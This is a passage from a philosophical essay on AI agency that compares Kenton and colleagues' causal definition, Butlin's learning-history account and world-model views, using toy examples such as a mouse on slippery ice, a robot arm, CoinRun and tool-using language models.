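Alex Flint, who writes on AI safety, has proposed that the agent within a larger system is the part that makes the system redirectable, meaning roughly that one can send it towards a different outcome. Kenton and colleagues reply that it isn't clear how to use this to find agents, because changing almost any variable will change what happens. Rolling a boulder into a stream redirects the water, for example. Redirection is stronger evidence of agency when the outcome matches the goal across many goals, and stronger still when reaching them takes different routes. Suppose a robot's target is a metre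 away behind a wall, and the only path to it begins by leading away. A rule that always closes the gap, as the thermostat's does, would leave the robot stuck against the wall. A policy that reaches untried targets throughout a maze of such walls must have learned something about the layout.

### A mouse that takes instructions

All of this assumes that the system's actions have the effects they had in training. To see what happens when they don't, we can return to the mouse on the ice, freeze its policy, and give it a goal input of "left" or "right". It always heads for the side given as its goal.

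Suppose the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9 and the mouse is told "left". As in the earlier calculation, it gets the cheese with probability 0.7 when three quarters of its moves go as intended. If the ice changes and only a quarter go as intended, this probability falls to 0.3. Heading right would now succeed with probability 0.7, but the mouse still heads left. If we instead count reaching the named side as success, the mouse's probability of success falls from 0.75 to 0.25, while the best possible policy still achieves 0.75. By Richens and colleagues' measure, the mouse's failure rate rises from 0 to two thirds. They assume that the effects of actions never change, so their definition doesn't require an agent to cope with new ice.

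In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) argue that we have to judge animals such as the mouse by how they behave in odd conditions, even if this seems unfair. They hold that an action is intentional only if it comes from a desire and a belief about what the action will bring about. Evolution can fit an animal's behaviour to its natural surroundings without either, so the behaviour will look rational there whether or not the animal has them. To find out whether it does, we have to put the animal where its actions have unusual effects.

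One of their examples is a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and would approach the signal and peck at it. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing. Because the signal no longer predicted food, the pecking died away, and the food returned. But the food made the signal attractive again, so the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Its behaviour changed when the effects of pecking changed, but not in a way that got it more food for long. The pigeon never settled on leaving the signal alone, which would have got it food every time.

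Psychologists define goal-directed behaviour by two tests, devaluation and contingency degradation, according to the review article *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. In contingency degradation, an animal that has learned to press a lever for food starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. Animals then press less. This test changes whether the action affects the outcome, while devaluation changes how much the outcome is worth. The instructed mouse passes a version of devaluation but fails a version of contingency degradation, because it would head for the named side even if its moves had no effect.

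Kenton and colleagues don't discuss a mouse that takes instructions, so anyone applying their definition to it must decide how to draw the causal graph.

Suppose first that the graph includes the instruction as a variable that the mouse observes. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice is then the whole rule "head for the named side". A new instruction changes the choice but not the rule, and changing the ice or moving the cheese doesn't change the rule either. Since none of these changes affects the rule, the algorithm won't label the mouse's choice a decision.

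Now suppose we leave the instruction out of the graph, and an automatic sign shows whichever side has the cheese more often. When an experimenter moves the cheese, the mouse begins to head for the other side, so the graph gets an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy. The mouse's choice needs a terminal edge to count as a decision, and the second condition for a terminal edge is that the response disappears once the mouse's choices have no effect. This arrow fails that condition, because the sign still follows the cheese and the mouse still follows the sign even if the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. The algorithm therefore again finds no decision.

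The result is different if the instructions come from a person who wants the mouse to get the cheese. She will say "right" to send the mouse left when the ice changes, but has no reason to change her instructions when the mouse's choices make no difference. If the graph leaves out her instructions, the arrow from the cheese meets both conditions and the algorithm labels the mouse's choice a decision, as it did with the thermometer when the graph left out its blueprint. If the graph includes her instruction, the algorithm identifies that as the decision, since she is the one who adapts and the mouse is her means of getting the cheese.

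The table shows the probability of getting the cheese when it is usually on the left. The last row describes a mouse that can learn while it runs.

| System | Usual ice | Just after the ice changes | After many more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen mouse, always told "left" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Frozen mouse and a person who chooses the instruction | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mouse that learns about the ice | 0.7 | 0.3 | close to 0.7 |

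The mouse's failure to meet the second condition is weaker evidence that it isn't an agent than its failure to get the cheese. When no move makes a difference, following an instruction has no downside, and many people would do it. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an agent always chooses the same way among equally good options.

The failure to get the cheese isn't decisive either, because the mouse may lack only information. Heyes and Dickinson warn of a similar mistake with rats. Rats that worked for a sucrose solution when hungry will work differently for it when thirsty only if they have already had a chance to consume it while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might see no change in the rats' behaviour and wrongly conclude that it wasn't intentional.

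A person would also go wrong on her first step onto the changed ice. If she couldn't form new memories, she would go wrong every morning, and nobody would conclude that she didn't want the cheese. But we could tell her about the ice, and then she would head the other way. The frozen mouse has no input for facts about the ice. We can enter "right" to send it left, but then we, rather than the mouse, have worked out what to do.

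A policy that learned about the ice during use wouldn't need this help. Suppose the mouse keeps a record of where its moves have taken it, and starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the ice is reversed. A slip is three times as likely on reversed ice as on normal ice, so each slip multiplies the odds of reversal by 3, and each move that goes as intended divides them by 3. Once the mouse has slipped three more times than it has moved as intended, the odds of reversal are 27 to 9, or 3 to 1, and it should start heading the other way. On reversed ice this takes six rounds on average. The policy's parameters can stay frozen throughout, because the record is part of its input.

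This would connect how the mouse chooses its moves to what those moves do, a connection the instructed mouse lacks. The mouse might still fail the second condition. If it considers only normal and reversed ice, it cannot conclude that its moves do nothing, and it will keep responding to the instruction.

### Whose goal it is

The phrase "its goals" has two senses in the argument for agency. A goal-conditioned policy plainly varies its behaviour with its goal inputs. It is plausible that anything which varies its behaviour with its goals is an agent, but only if "its goals" means goals it really has. A critic can say that the robot arm has no such goals, only targets that other people enter.

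Taylor-Davies and colleagues note that most goal-conditioned methods use goals that someone has specified in advance, and they cite work by Colas and colleagues (2022) on systems that learn to generate their own. GRILL, the method Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose, falls between the two because its high-level policy picks a goal from a fixed set. A low-level policy takes that goal as an input and chooses the moves. In one task, two players move around a grid. A corner gives a reward only if both players go there, and a corner that rewards one player may give the other nothing. The centre square gives a reward of just 0.2, but either player can collect it alone. The high-level policy receives a noisy cue about its partner's goal. It can make a mistake by picking a corner that gives it no reward, a corner that its partner has no reason to visit, or the centre when its partner would have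 joined it in a corner.

GRILL's goals come from outside its low-level policy but from inside the whole system, so whether they count as external depends on where we draw the boundary. Taylor-Davies and colleagues reason that the best low-level policy is the same for every player, whatever that player wants. We could therefore disconnect the high-level policy, the part that decides which goal is worth pursuing, and type in the same goals ourselves. The low-level policy would make the same moves, so it would be strange if this changed whether it is an agent.

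A system that chooses its own targets is still subject to outside influence. For example, the researchers' reward shaped how GRILL's high-level policy chooses. People don't choose all of their aims either, since nobody decides to feel hungry.

We also don't usually think people stop being agents when they follow orders. A taxi driver goes wherever her passengers ask, but she picks the route and avoids the roadworks. If anything, she seems more clearly an agent than someone who wanders about town with no destination.

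The critic can answer that the driver accepts each destination for a reason of her own, such as earning the fare. This reason also limits what she will accept, so she won't drive into the river if a passenger asks her to. We could attribute to the arm a standing goal of moving the block to whatever position someone enters, but it has no other goals to weigh against that one. Zhao's planning systems can in effect turn down an instruction by rejecting targets they estimate to be impossible, but they never reject a target because it conflicts with another goal.

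This difference is real but seems to concern autonomy more than agency. Dung's account separates the two because a system can be good at achieving a goal it had no part in choosing. Barandiaran and colleagues would disagree, since they require an agent's norms to be its own. But by their standard, a target that GRILL picks for itself is no better than one a person types in, because neither has anything to do with keeping the system in existence.

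### The robot arm and the language model

The robot arm is an agent in a limited sense if it can reach targets that weren't in its training. When someone nudges the block off course, the arm brings it back, and when someone changes the target, the arm moves the block to the new one. It can do this only while its motors work as they did in training. If an electrician reversed the wires to a motor, the arm could push the block further away each time it tried to correct the block's position, and it wouldn't learn from these failures. The arm alone is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But a definition that excludes the arm also ignores an ability that its users depend on and that the stuck Atari player doesn't have. It seems more accurate to say that the arm pursues its targets but can't find out what its actions do.

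A language model answering one prompt takes its goal from the prompt, and people constantly give such models tasks that nobody trained them on. Unlike the mouse, the model can also receive information about what its output will do. Suppose a user tells the model that a program will reverse the letters of its answer before the user sees it, and asks it to make sure that the user sees "stop". If the model writes "pots", it has adjusted its action to a change in the action's effects even though its parameters are frozen, which the arm can't do. But the model gets no information about what its answer led to. If nobody mentions the reversing program, the model will write "stop", the user will see "pots", and the model will have no chance to correct it. So the model can be an agent with respect to the answer it is asked to produce and the effects of that answer that the prompt describes, but it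 can't keep pursuing an outcome after it has stopped writing.

The same model in a loop with tools has the best claim of the three to being an agent. If its first attempt comes out backwards, it sees the result and can reverse the letters on its second, even if no one has told it about the program. It can adapt its actions to its task, handle new tasks, and learn what its actions do as it works. Getting its task from a user doesn't make it less of an agent, just as taking a passenger's request doesn't make the taxi driver less of one.

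A looped model can have these abilities, but whether a given model uses them has to be tested. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested on grids sometimes collected a key that opened nothing, although its map showed no door. In those runs it behaved rather like a rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A looped model can pursue a goal and still have habits, as rats do, so an observer has to test its actions separately to find out which ones serve the goal.

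## Whether the training history matters

A rat that presses a lever out of habit no longer presses for the food, but it has the habit because pressing used to bring food. The tests so far depend only on what a system does, or would do if its goal or the effects of its actions changed, and not on how it came to do it. Some philosophers hold that whether a movement is an action also depends on how the system came to make it. If they are right, two systems could be identical in every part and behave in the same way, yet only one would be an agent.

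### Behaviour that learning put in place

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and he explained "governed" in terms of learning. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output counts as an action if it meets these conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that goes with some feature of its environment.
2. The system has learned to produce the output when it is in that state.
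3. It learned this partly because the state goes with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at things as it explores, and red pellets taste good to it. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. Each tasty pellet strengthens the link between that state and pecking, so the bird learns to pick out red pellets. The link forms because the state is a good sign that a red pellet is present. Dretske concludes that the state now represents a red pellet, and that being in it amounts to believing one is there.

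The theory relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause, which Dretske illustrates with a computer in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the program explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses the example of a thermostat, where a drop in temperature triggers the heater, but someone's earlier wiring explains why the drop turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske calls the wiring a structuring cause, and he thinks we cite this kind of cause when we explain an action by its reasons. Nerve signals trigger the bird's peck, and its past meals explain why those signals lead to pecking.

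A thermostat has an internal state that varies with the temperature and controls the heater, but it didn't learn to use that state. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design don't. Butlin's main reply is that without a learning requirement, plants and thermostats would be agents. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, one of Dretske's examples, change colour at the height of summer, and few people would call that an action. Butlin's reply won't persuade anyone who is happy to call a thermostat a very simple agent.

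Räz (2016) gives a more informative reason in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, arguing that agents must control what they do and can acquire that control only by learning. His example is a small program that defends a line. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to block it by moving the same way. At first, both moves have a weight of 1 for each arrow, so the program chooses between them at random. In the simplest version, every successful block adds 1 to the weight of that move for that arrow. The probability of the correct move is 2/3 after one success and 9/10 after eight.

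In the first round, the designers' choices and a random generator explain everything the program does, so Räz doesn't count its output as an action. Later outputs depend on weights that nobody chose, and he counts these outputs as actions in a very rudimentary sense. A program with the right moves hard-coded would block every attack from the start, but Räz doesn't grant it even rudimentary agency, because its designers chose every move.

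The designers of the learning program still decide what counts as a success. Sripada makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general, because the reward function must be set in advance and learning can't revise it. So at most the program gains control over the means it uses to succeed.

Ludwig also objects that Dretske's model of a belief is too rigid. The bird's state always leads to pecking, but a man who believes you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A goal-conditioned policy has a simple version of this flexibility. The internal state that goes with being in cell 3 of the corridor must lead to a move left when the goal is cell 1 and a move right when the goal is cell 5. Learning can produce such a policy, so the objection doesn't refute Dretske's general idea, though a single link between a state and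 a movement is a poor model of it.

### Learning what an action makes possible

Butlin agrees with Dretske that agents must learn, but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. In the image classifier AlexNet, photographs of pandas produce a distinctive pattern of activity, which leads to the answer "panda". Training established this link because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Having a function doesn't make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

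Butlin's amendment requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. This means that information about how outputs change later inputs must influence the process that shapes the outputs, and that process must have the function of increasing some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

A single update in Q-learning illustrates the difference. Suppose that climbing a ladder in a game scores nothing. The player's current estimate for climbing is 4, the best estimate on the screen it reaches is 10, and γ is 0.9. The error term, which Butlin calls the temporal difference error, is

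0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5

so the estimate for climbing goes up. If climbing had led to a screen where the best estimate was 2, the error would have been 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2, and the estimate would have gone down. The player makes the same move and gets the same reward in both cases, but the next screen determines whether it becomes more or less likely to climb.

Suppose AlexNet gives "panda" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a panda. The usual training rule pushes its score for "panda" up in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. That number depends on AlexNet's answer and the correct label, not on which photograph comes next. AlexNet therefore can't learn to give an answer because of what it will lead to.

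Räz's defender doesn't seem to meet the amended standard either, because its moves don't affect which arrow the attacker shows next. Butlin reaches a similar conclusion about bandit problems, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler at several slot machines. Finding the best machine may take skill, but playing one doesn't change the situation. The causal definition is broader here, since a system that learns which machine pays best would choose differently if the odds changed.

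The table gives Butlin's verdicts on several kinds of system.

| System | Where its choices come from | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | passes credit for rewards back to earlier actions | yes |
| R-Max, a model-based method | learns what each action leads to, then looks several steps ahead | yes |
| Monte Carlo control | averages the total reward that followed each action over many episodes | yes |
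| Frozen policy | earlier reinforcement learning | yes |
| Bandit learner | learns which option pays best | not generally |
| Planner without learning | searches a model that its programmer supplied | no |
| GPT-3 and PaLM, before further training | learned to predict the next word | no |

Monte Carlo control shows that the criterion is easy to meet. It qualifies without recording which states an action leads to, because those states affect the totals it averages. Butlin excludes planners because they depend so heavily on what their programmers knew. This is harder to accept, since a planner compares possible futures and picks the best, which brings it closer to agency on Ngo's list of abilities than a table of averages is.

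### A mimic and a chance duplicate

Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a network to play a game, and record which button it presses on every screen. They then use supervised learning to train a second network, which learns to press exactly the same buttons. Butlin holds that the first network is an agent and the second isn't. The first network makes each move because it is useful, but usefulness affects the second network only through the recordings, and the same training would have copied a bad player just as accurately.

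No behavioural test could distinguish the first network from the mimic. Both would score the same on MEG, and both would go wrong in the same way if someone reversed the joystick. Butlin distinguishes them by what explains their behaviour. The first network climbs the ladder because climbing led to higher scores, while the mimic climbs because the first network did. This difference is real, but it is less clear that "agent" is the right word for it, since the same scores indirectly explain why the mimic climbs.

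Davidson's 1987 story of Swampman removes even that indirect connection. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson denied that it has any thoughts, because it has never learned anything. It can't recognise his friends, for example, since it has never met them.

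Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) defends the same conclusion for a different reason. She thinks that an organ's function comes from its evolutionary history, and the replica's brain has none, so thinking is no more its function than anything else it could be used for. She argues that the replica therefore can't use its brain correctly or incorrectly. This means it can't think truly or falsely, and she concludes that it doesn't think at all. Butlin accepts that such a duplicate would not immediately be an agent.

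Many philosophers find this incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues, who gave the Swampman case as their main reason for rejecting history-based theories of mental content. Ludwig argues that if you became convinced you had existed for only five minutes, you would still be comfortable explaining what you do by your reasons, for example that you were reaching for a glass because you were thirsty. When we ask people for their reasons, we don't seem to be asking about their distant past.

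Millikan argues that the disagreement over whether the replica thinks is about more than words, because a science of psychology needs a group whose members resemble one another for a good reason. People do, since they inherit copies of genes from a common pool. The replica resembles Davidson because of its physical structure, but she finds no comparable reason for it to resemble people in general. She contrasts this with William James's story of campers who argued about whether a man had gone round a squirrel. He had walked round its tree, but the squirrel had kept to the far side of the trunk and faced him the whole time. That disagreement was only about words, because "going round" has two senses that usually apply together, and only one applied here.

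In her reply, she concedes that physical structure is enough to predict the replica's behavior from what we know of Davidson. This matters for neural networks, because developers routinely copy the same parameters to many computers and expect every copy to respond the same way. Those copies inherit a history from the original network, but if a random generator happened to produce the same parameters, we could predict the resulting network equally well. A history can add a standard of success. Butlin can call it a mistake when a trained player walks off a ledge, but not when a randomly generated player does.

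The duplicate might become an agent once it begins to learn. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests something similar for machines, which engineers could load with internal states that would start to represent things later. But suppose we load the game player with correct estimates, such as 9 for climbing the ladder. The error is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so learning never changes the estimate. Butlin holds that systems become agents gradually, as learning explains more of what they do, and it isn't clear whether learning explains anything this player does.

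Biology suggests a possible answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, natural selection can keep acting on a trait that everyone in a species has, by weeding out harmful mutations. Similarly, if learning would correct a wrong estimate, that could help explain why the right one persists. The loaded player could then become an agent without any change in its parameters. This is consistent with Butlin's view, but it shows how far that view separates agency from a system's present abilities.

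### Opposite verdicts on a frozen policy

Butlin considers defining agents as systems that can learn in the right way. On that definition, an untrained learner would already be an agent, and would stop being one when its engineers stopped it from learning. He prefers to start from actions and ask what caused them. An untrained learner that presses buttons at random isn't acting, but a trained one is, and it keeps acting after training stops.

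Unlike Butlin, Kenton and colleagues don't count most frozen policies as agents, because a frozen policy wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. They and Butlin can agree on all the facts about the Atari player and its training. Butlin treats the player's moves as actions because of the training process that produced them, while Kenton and colleagues attribute the agency to a system that includes that process.

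Butlin also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whose adaptation counts toward agency. Kenton and colleagues treat the design of a thermostat like the training of a network, but Butlin distinguishes the two cases because the thermostat itself never learned.

Butlin can describe the frozen player with a reversed joystick as pursuing a high score and failing. The causal definition emphasizes that the player will keep failing. That is more useful for predicting how a network will behave in changed conditions, but it doesn't make Butlin's description false.

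A system's behaviour often leaves open which goal it has. Its training history can be used to identify one, but that goal may predict its behaviour poorly. On Butlin's account, reinforcement learning gives a system the goal of getting more of the reward that shaped it. The *CoinRun* network was rewarded for getting the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. It therefore fails at its own goal, on this account, whenever it misses a coin, and predictions of its next run based on that goal would often be wrong.

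The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem that Dretske found in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north, and evolution selected for both together.

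In CoinRun, training likewise selected for reaching the coin and going right together, so we can't tell from the network's history which of the two it learned to respond to. Butlin allows for this, since he says his account of goals isn't meant to describe goal-directed as opposed to habitual behaviour. On his account, we can judge the network against its training objective, but we still need experiments to find the goal that best predicts its behaviour.

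### Supervised updates on a system's own runs

Goal-conditioned supervised learning is a hard case for Butlin because the system acts, records where it ends up, and then learns by supervised updates to repeat the actions that led there.

There is a good argument that it doesn't meet his criterion. The update treats the recorded action as the correct answer and makes it more probable, much as AlexNet's training does with a label. The algorithm doesn't score the run with a reward, and it discards the goal that the system started with. It can also get an action's usefulness wrong, as in the earlier risky-jump example, where the relabelled runs don't show how often jumping fails.

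The opposing argument is that the recorded outcomes carry information about what actions lead to. Suppose the system is in cell 2 of the corridor, presses "right" and arrives in cell 3. It learns to press "right" when it is in cell 2 and its goal is cell 3. If someone had reversed the controls before training, it would have learned from its own runs to press "left", while a mimic trained on recordings from before the reversal would still have learned to press "right". The method also has the function of making the system better at reaching goals, because Ghosh and colleagues designed it to do that.

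Which side is right depends on what we include in the learning process. The update in goal-conditioned supervised learning is supervised, but in a sense DQN's is too. DQN adjusts its weights to bring an output closer to a target number, and this counts as reinforcement learning because the target includes the reward and an estimate for the next screen. If we judge DQN by how it constructs its targets, we should judge goal-conditioned supervised learning the same way. It then meets the criterion despite the label "supervised", at least where chance plays little part.

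It may also matter whether the runs are the system's own. A new network that has never acted could learn from the same recordings, with the same relabelled goals. Information about the outcomes of actions would still shape it, which seems to satisfy the wording of Butlin's criterion. But when he discusses language models, Butlin requires training in which the system's own outputs affect its later inputs, and the new network has had no such training.

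### Language models

Text describes many actions along with their outcomes. For example, records of chess games usually give the result before the moves, so a model trained to predict them can learn which moves White tends to make in games that White wins. Even so, Butlin concluded in 2022 that models trained only to predict text aren't agents. When a model is in use, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so choosing words with this in mind would help. But its predictions during training don't affect which passage it gets next.

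Butlin doesn't think comparing possible continuations is enough to change this. Some translation systems use beam search, which builds several candidate sentences and compares their probabilities before outputting one. These systems choose a sentence because it is probable, without considering its effect on later inputs. But he thinks skill at prediction could be a step towards agency. A chatbot that could predict how users would respond to a remark, and evaluate those responses, could choose its remarks for their effects.

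Developers now usually follow text prediction with other kinds of training, and the criterion doesn't apply to all of them in the same way. In one kind, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the model gets feedback on single answers. If we count the whole answer as one output, this looks like a bandit problem, because the model gives an answer, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated prompt. If we count each word as an output, every answer is an episode in which early words affect later ones.

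Sripada's 2026 slides describe reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems, and show a language model reasoning through a puzzle. Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin, and the model has to say how many sisters Martin has. It first works out that there are three girls in the family and then answers "three". Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it counts the girls first and 50% of the time when it answers at once. If a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, counting first has a value of 0.9 and answering at once has a value of 0.5. Training will therefore favour counting, even though the counting step receives no reward itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its 2025 reasoning model, R1, with rewards for correct final answers.

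By Butlin's criterion, a model trained in this way is an agent if each word counts as an output, but it may not be if the output is the whole answer. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation system because the system selects a sentence before it produces anything. The word seems a better unit for a model that writes one word at a time. But without tools, the only later inputs the model learns to influence are its own words.

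Reinforcement learning over many tool-using steps is a much clearer case. OpenAI trained the model behind Codex, its 2025 programming tool, on real programming tasks in which the model could run tests until they passed. Opening an error log earns no reward, but it may show which line to change, and changing that line may make the tests pass. Each result comes from a computer that the model's earlier actions have altered, so we can't reasonably treat the whole episode as a single output. Training that rewards the final result is sensitive to instrumental value in the way Butlin requires, and on his view the model remains an agent after its developer freezes its weights.

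This verdict may not apply to everything the model does. It may run the tests because doing so led to rewards, or because programmers in its training text usually ran them. On Butlin's account, running the tests is an action in the first case and closer to mimicry in the second, and both causes could contribute to a single habit.

Mimics of the kind Butlin describes are also common among language models. Developers often train a small model to reproduce a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. DeepSeek did this with R1, using supervised learning alone to train several smaller models on its answers. If someone did the same with a model trained to use tools, the copy might repair programs in the same loop by the same steps, but it would not be an agent on Butlin's account. An observer who had only the two models' parameters might be unable to tell which was which without asking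 the developers how they had trained them.

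## World models and acting for reasons

Two language models might repair a program by the same steps, whatever their training histories, but this wouldn't show whether either of them represents the effects of those steps. Davidson thought that acting for a reason requires a belief about the action. Some recent accounts of artificial agency similarly require a world model, meaning information in the system from which one can compute the probable effects of its actions.

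### Choosing by looking ahead

The can-collecting robot could decide where to go in two ways. One version has learned action values by Q-learning: 2 for picking up the two cans at its wheels, and 2.43 for driving into the next room. Another version has learned a model, which predicts that driving in and crossing the room will bring the robot to three cans, each worth 1. Before it moves, this robot calculates 0.9² × 3 = 2.43. Both versions drive into the next room.

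Suppose someone takes away two of the three cans and updates the second robot's model. That robot recalculates the value of driving in, gets 0.81, and picks up the two cans at its wheels instead. The first robot has only the number 2.43, with no separate record of the cans to correct. Even if it applies every correction in full, it has to make three trips before its estimate for driving in falls to 0.81.

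Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that this kind of difference marks two forms of agency. Reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but those that search forward through a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

Davidson's theory helps explain why this is plausible. The second robot's prediction that driving in leads to cans plays the part of a belief about the action, and the value it gives to cans plays the part of a desire. The robot calculates its choice from the two. Davidson also wanted to separate the reason a person acts on from reasons she merely has. With a search procedure, we can often do this by checking which predicted outcome determined the choice.

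Some would deny that looking ahead is enough. Dung's condition for acting for reasons includes being able to reflect on them, and a robot that multiplies 0.81 by 3 isn't reflecting on reasons.

Butlin's claim is also about systems that learn. His earlier account denies that a planner is an agent if its programmer supplied the model. Together, they imply that a hand-built chess program doesn't act for reasons, even if it looks ten moves ahead and picks a move because of where it leads. A program that had learned the same model and ran the same search could act for reasons. This is hard to accept if looking ahead is what makes a system act for reasons.

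### Modelling outcomes as the essence of agency

Butlin treats forward search as the mark of one sophisticated form of agency. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, goes further and proposes that the essential property of every agent is an ability to make counterfactual models, which cover the outcomes of actions it doesn't take as well as those it does. He calls this property "super-explanatory", meaning roughly that it accounts for the other things agents have in common. He also treats agency as a functional kind, so machines as well as animals can be agents.

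This would meet Millikan's demand that the members of a scientific kind resemble one another for a good reason. She found the reason in shared history. If Davoody Beni is right, agents resemble one another because they all model outcomes, and a chance duplicate that models outcomes is an agent from its first moment. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, similarly propose three criteria for minimal agency, one of which is that a system's actions follow rationally from a world model.

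Whether a system is an agent then depends on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators, learned simulators and networks that predict observations and actions together. In a strict sense, a model has separate parts for what an action leads to and what that outcome is worth. The frozen Atari player has no such model, so it would not be an agent, and neither would a very simple animal that only repeats what has worked. In a loose sense, a system has a model if its structure reflects its surroundings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has written that an agent doesn't have a model of its world but is one. That reading makes it difficult to exclude the thermostat, whose wiring reflects the fact that heaters warm rooms.

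Davoody Beni calls his definition deliberately flexible and inclusive. That helps it cover both bacteria and robots, but it explains less the more loosely we use "model".

### Whether competence requires a model

If competence required a world model, we could infer the model from the competence and avoid some of this dispute. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks denied that it does. He thought a robot could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, since the world is its own best model.

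The best-known argument on the other side is the good regulator theorem, published in 1970 by Conant and Ashby, who claimed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues think the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic, but nobody could learn anything about the world from it.

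Their own theorem concerns goal-conditioned policies that are competent at many goals. They measure competence by the failure rate δ, which is the relative shortfall in success from the maintenance robot example, and by the goal depth, which is the number of sub-goals the policy may have to achieve in order. "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. A bounded goal-conditioned agent keeps its failure rate at or below δ for every goal up to a given depth, including goals that offer a choice between sequences.

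The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the system can get from any state to any other, that the effects of actions don't change over time, and that the system sees the full state and never acts at random. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate the probability that any action in any state leads to any particular next state, using only the policy and the freedom to give it goals.

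### Ten tries at a door

Suppose a robot stands in front of a stiff door. When it pushes, the door opens and the robot ends up in the next room with probability 0.7. We don't know this number, and we want to find it from the robot's policy. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- beep, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times, or
- flash a light, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times.

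After each push, the robot returns to the door for the next. It can't affect how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which outcome to bet on, and its first action reveals the bet. We can therefore repeat the question with different values of k and look only at whether the robot beeps or flashes, without letting it push the door.

The number of successes in ten tries follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

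| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | flash |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | flash |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | beep |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | beep |

An ideal policy switches from flashing to beeping at k = 7, and dividing by the number of tries gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. The estimate is exact only because the numbers are convenient. An ideal policy would also switch at k = 7 for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten tries can't narrow the probability further.

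A policy with a nonzero failure rate may switch at the wrong k, but not far from the right one. If the robot beeps at k = 6, its best chance of success is 0.350 instead of 0.650, which is a failure rate of 0.46. If it still flashes at k = 7, its failure rate is 0.38. A policy with a failure rate below 0.38 therefore has to switch at 7, and one with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

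In general, let p be the true probability, p̂ the estimate and n the number of tries. Each try adds two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting the specified result, and the signal at the start adds one more, so the goals have a depth of 2n + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with ten tries and no failures, this guarantees an error of no more than 0.145. Guaranteeing 0.01 takes 2,100 tries, or 21,000 if the failure rate is 0.9. For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the number of tries, n, grows. Even a policy that usually fails must therefore reflect the door's behaviour very accurately if it keeps to that failure rate on sufficiently long goals. When the failure rate, δ, is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

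The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a push breaks the door with probability 0.001, the best bet is that a hundred pushes won't break it, and the same is true if the probability is 0.005. A policy could be perfect at these goals without distinguishing the two probabilities.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete approximate model of the environment. The observer uses several goals to find the environment, which makes the procedure the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer uses several environments to find the goal.

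### Goals that end with the next step

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for policies that are competent only at goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues show that no other method could give one, at least for goals that the system must achieve immediately after its first action. Suppose a robot has one move to get through the door, and pushing and pulling work equally well. Pushing is then an optimal action whether it works one time in ten or nine times in ten. Since a perfect policy can be the same in both cases, no procedure could recover the probability from it.

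This result is a problem for anyone who considers modelling outcomes essential to agency but also wants to count very simple systems as agents. Kenton and colleagues count the mouse on the ice as an agent, but the mouse can make the best choice every time without any estimate of how often it slips. It might still have such a model, but its success gives us no reason to think so.

### An experiment with planners

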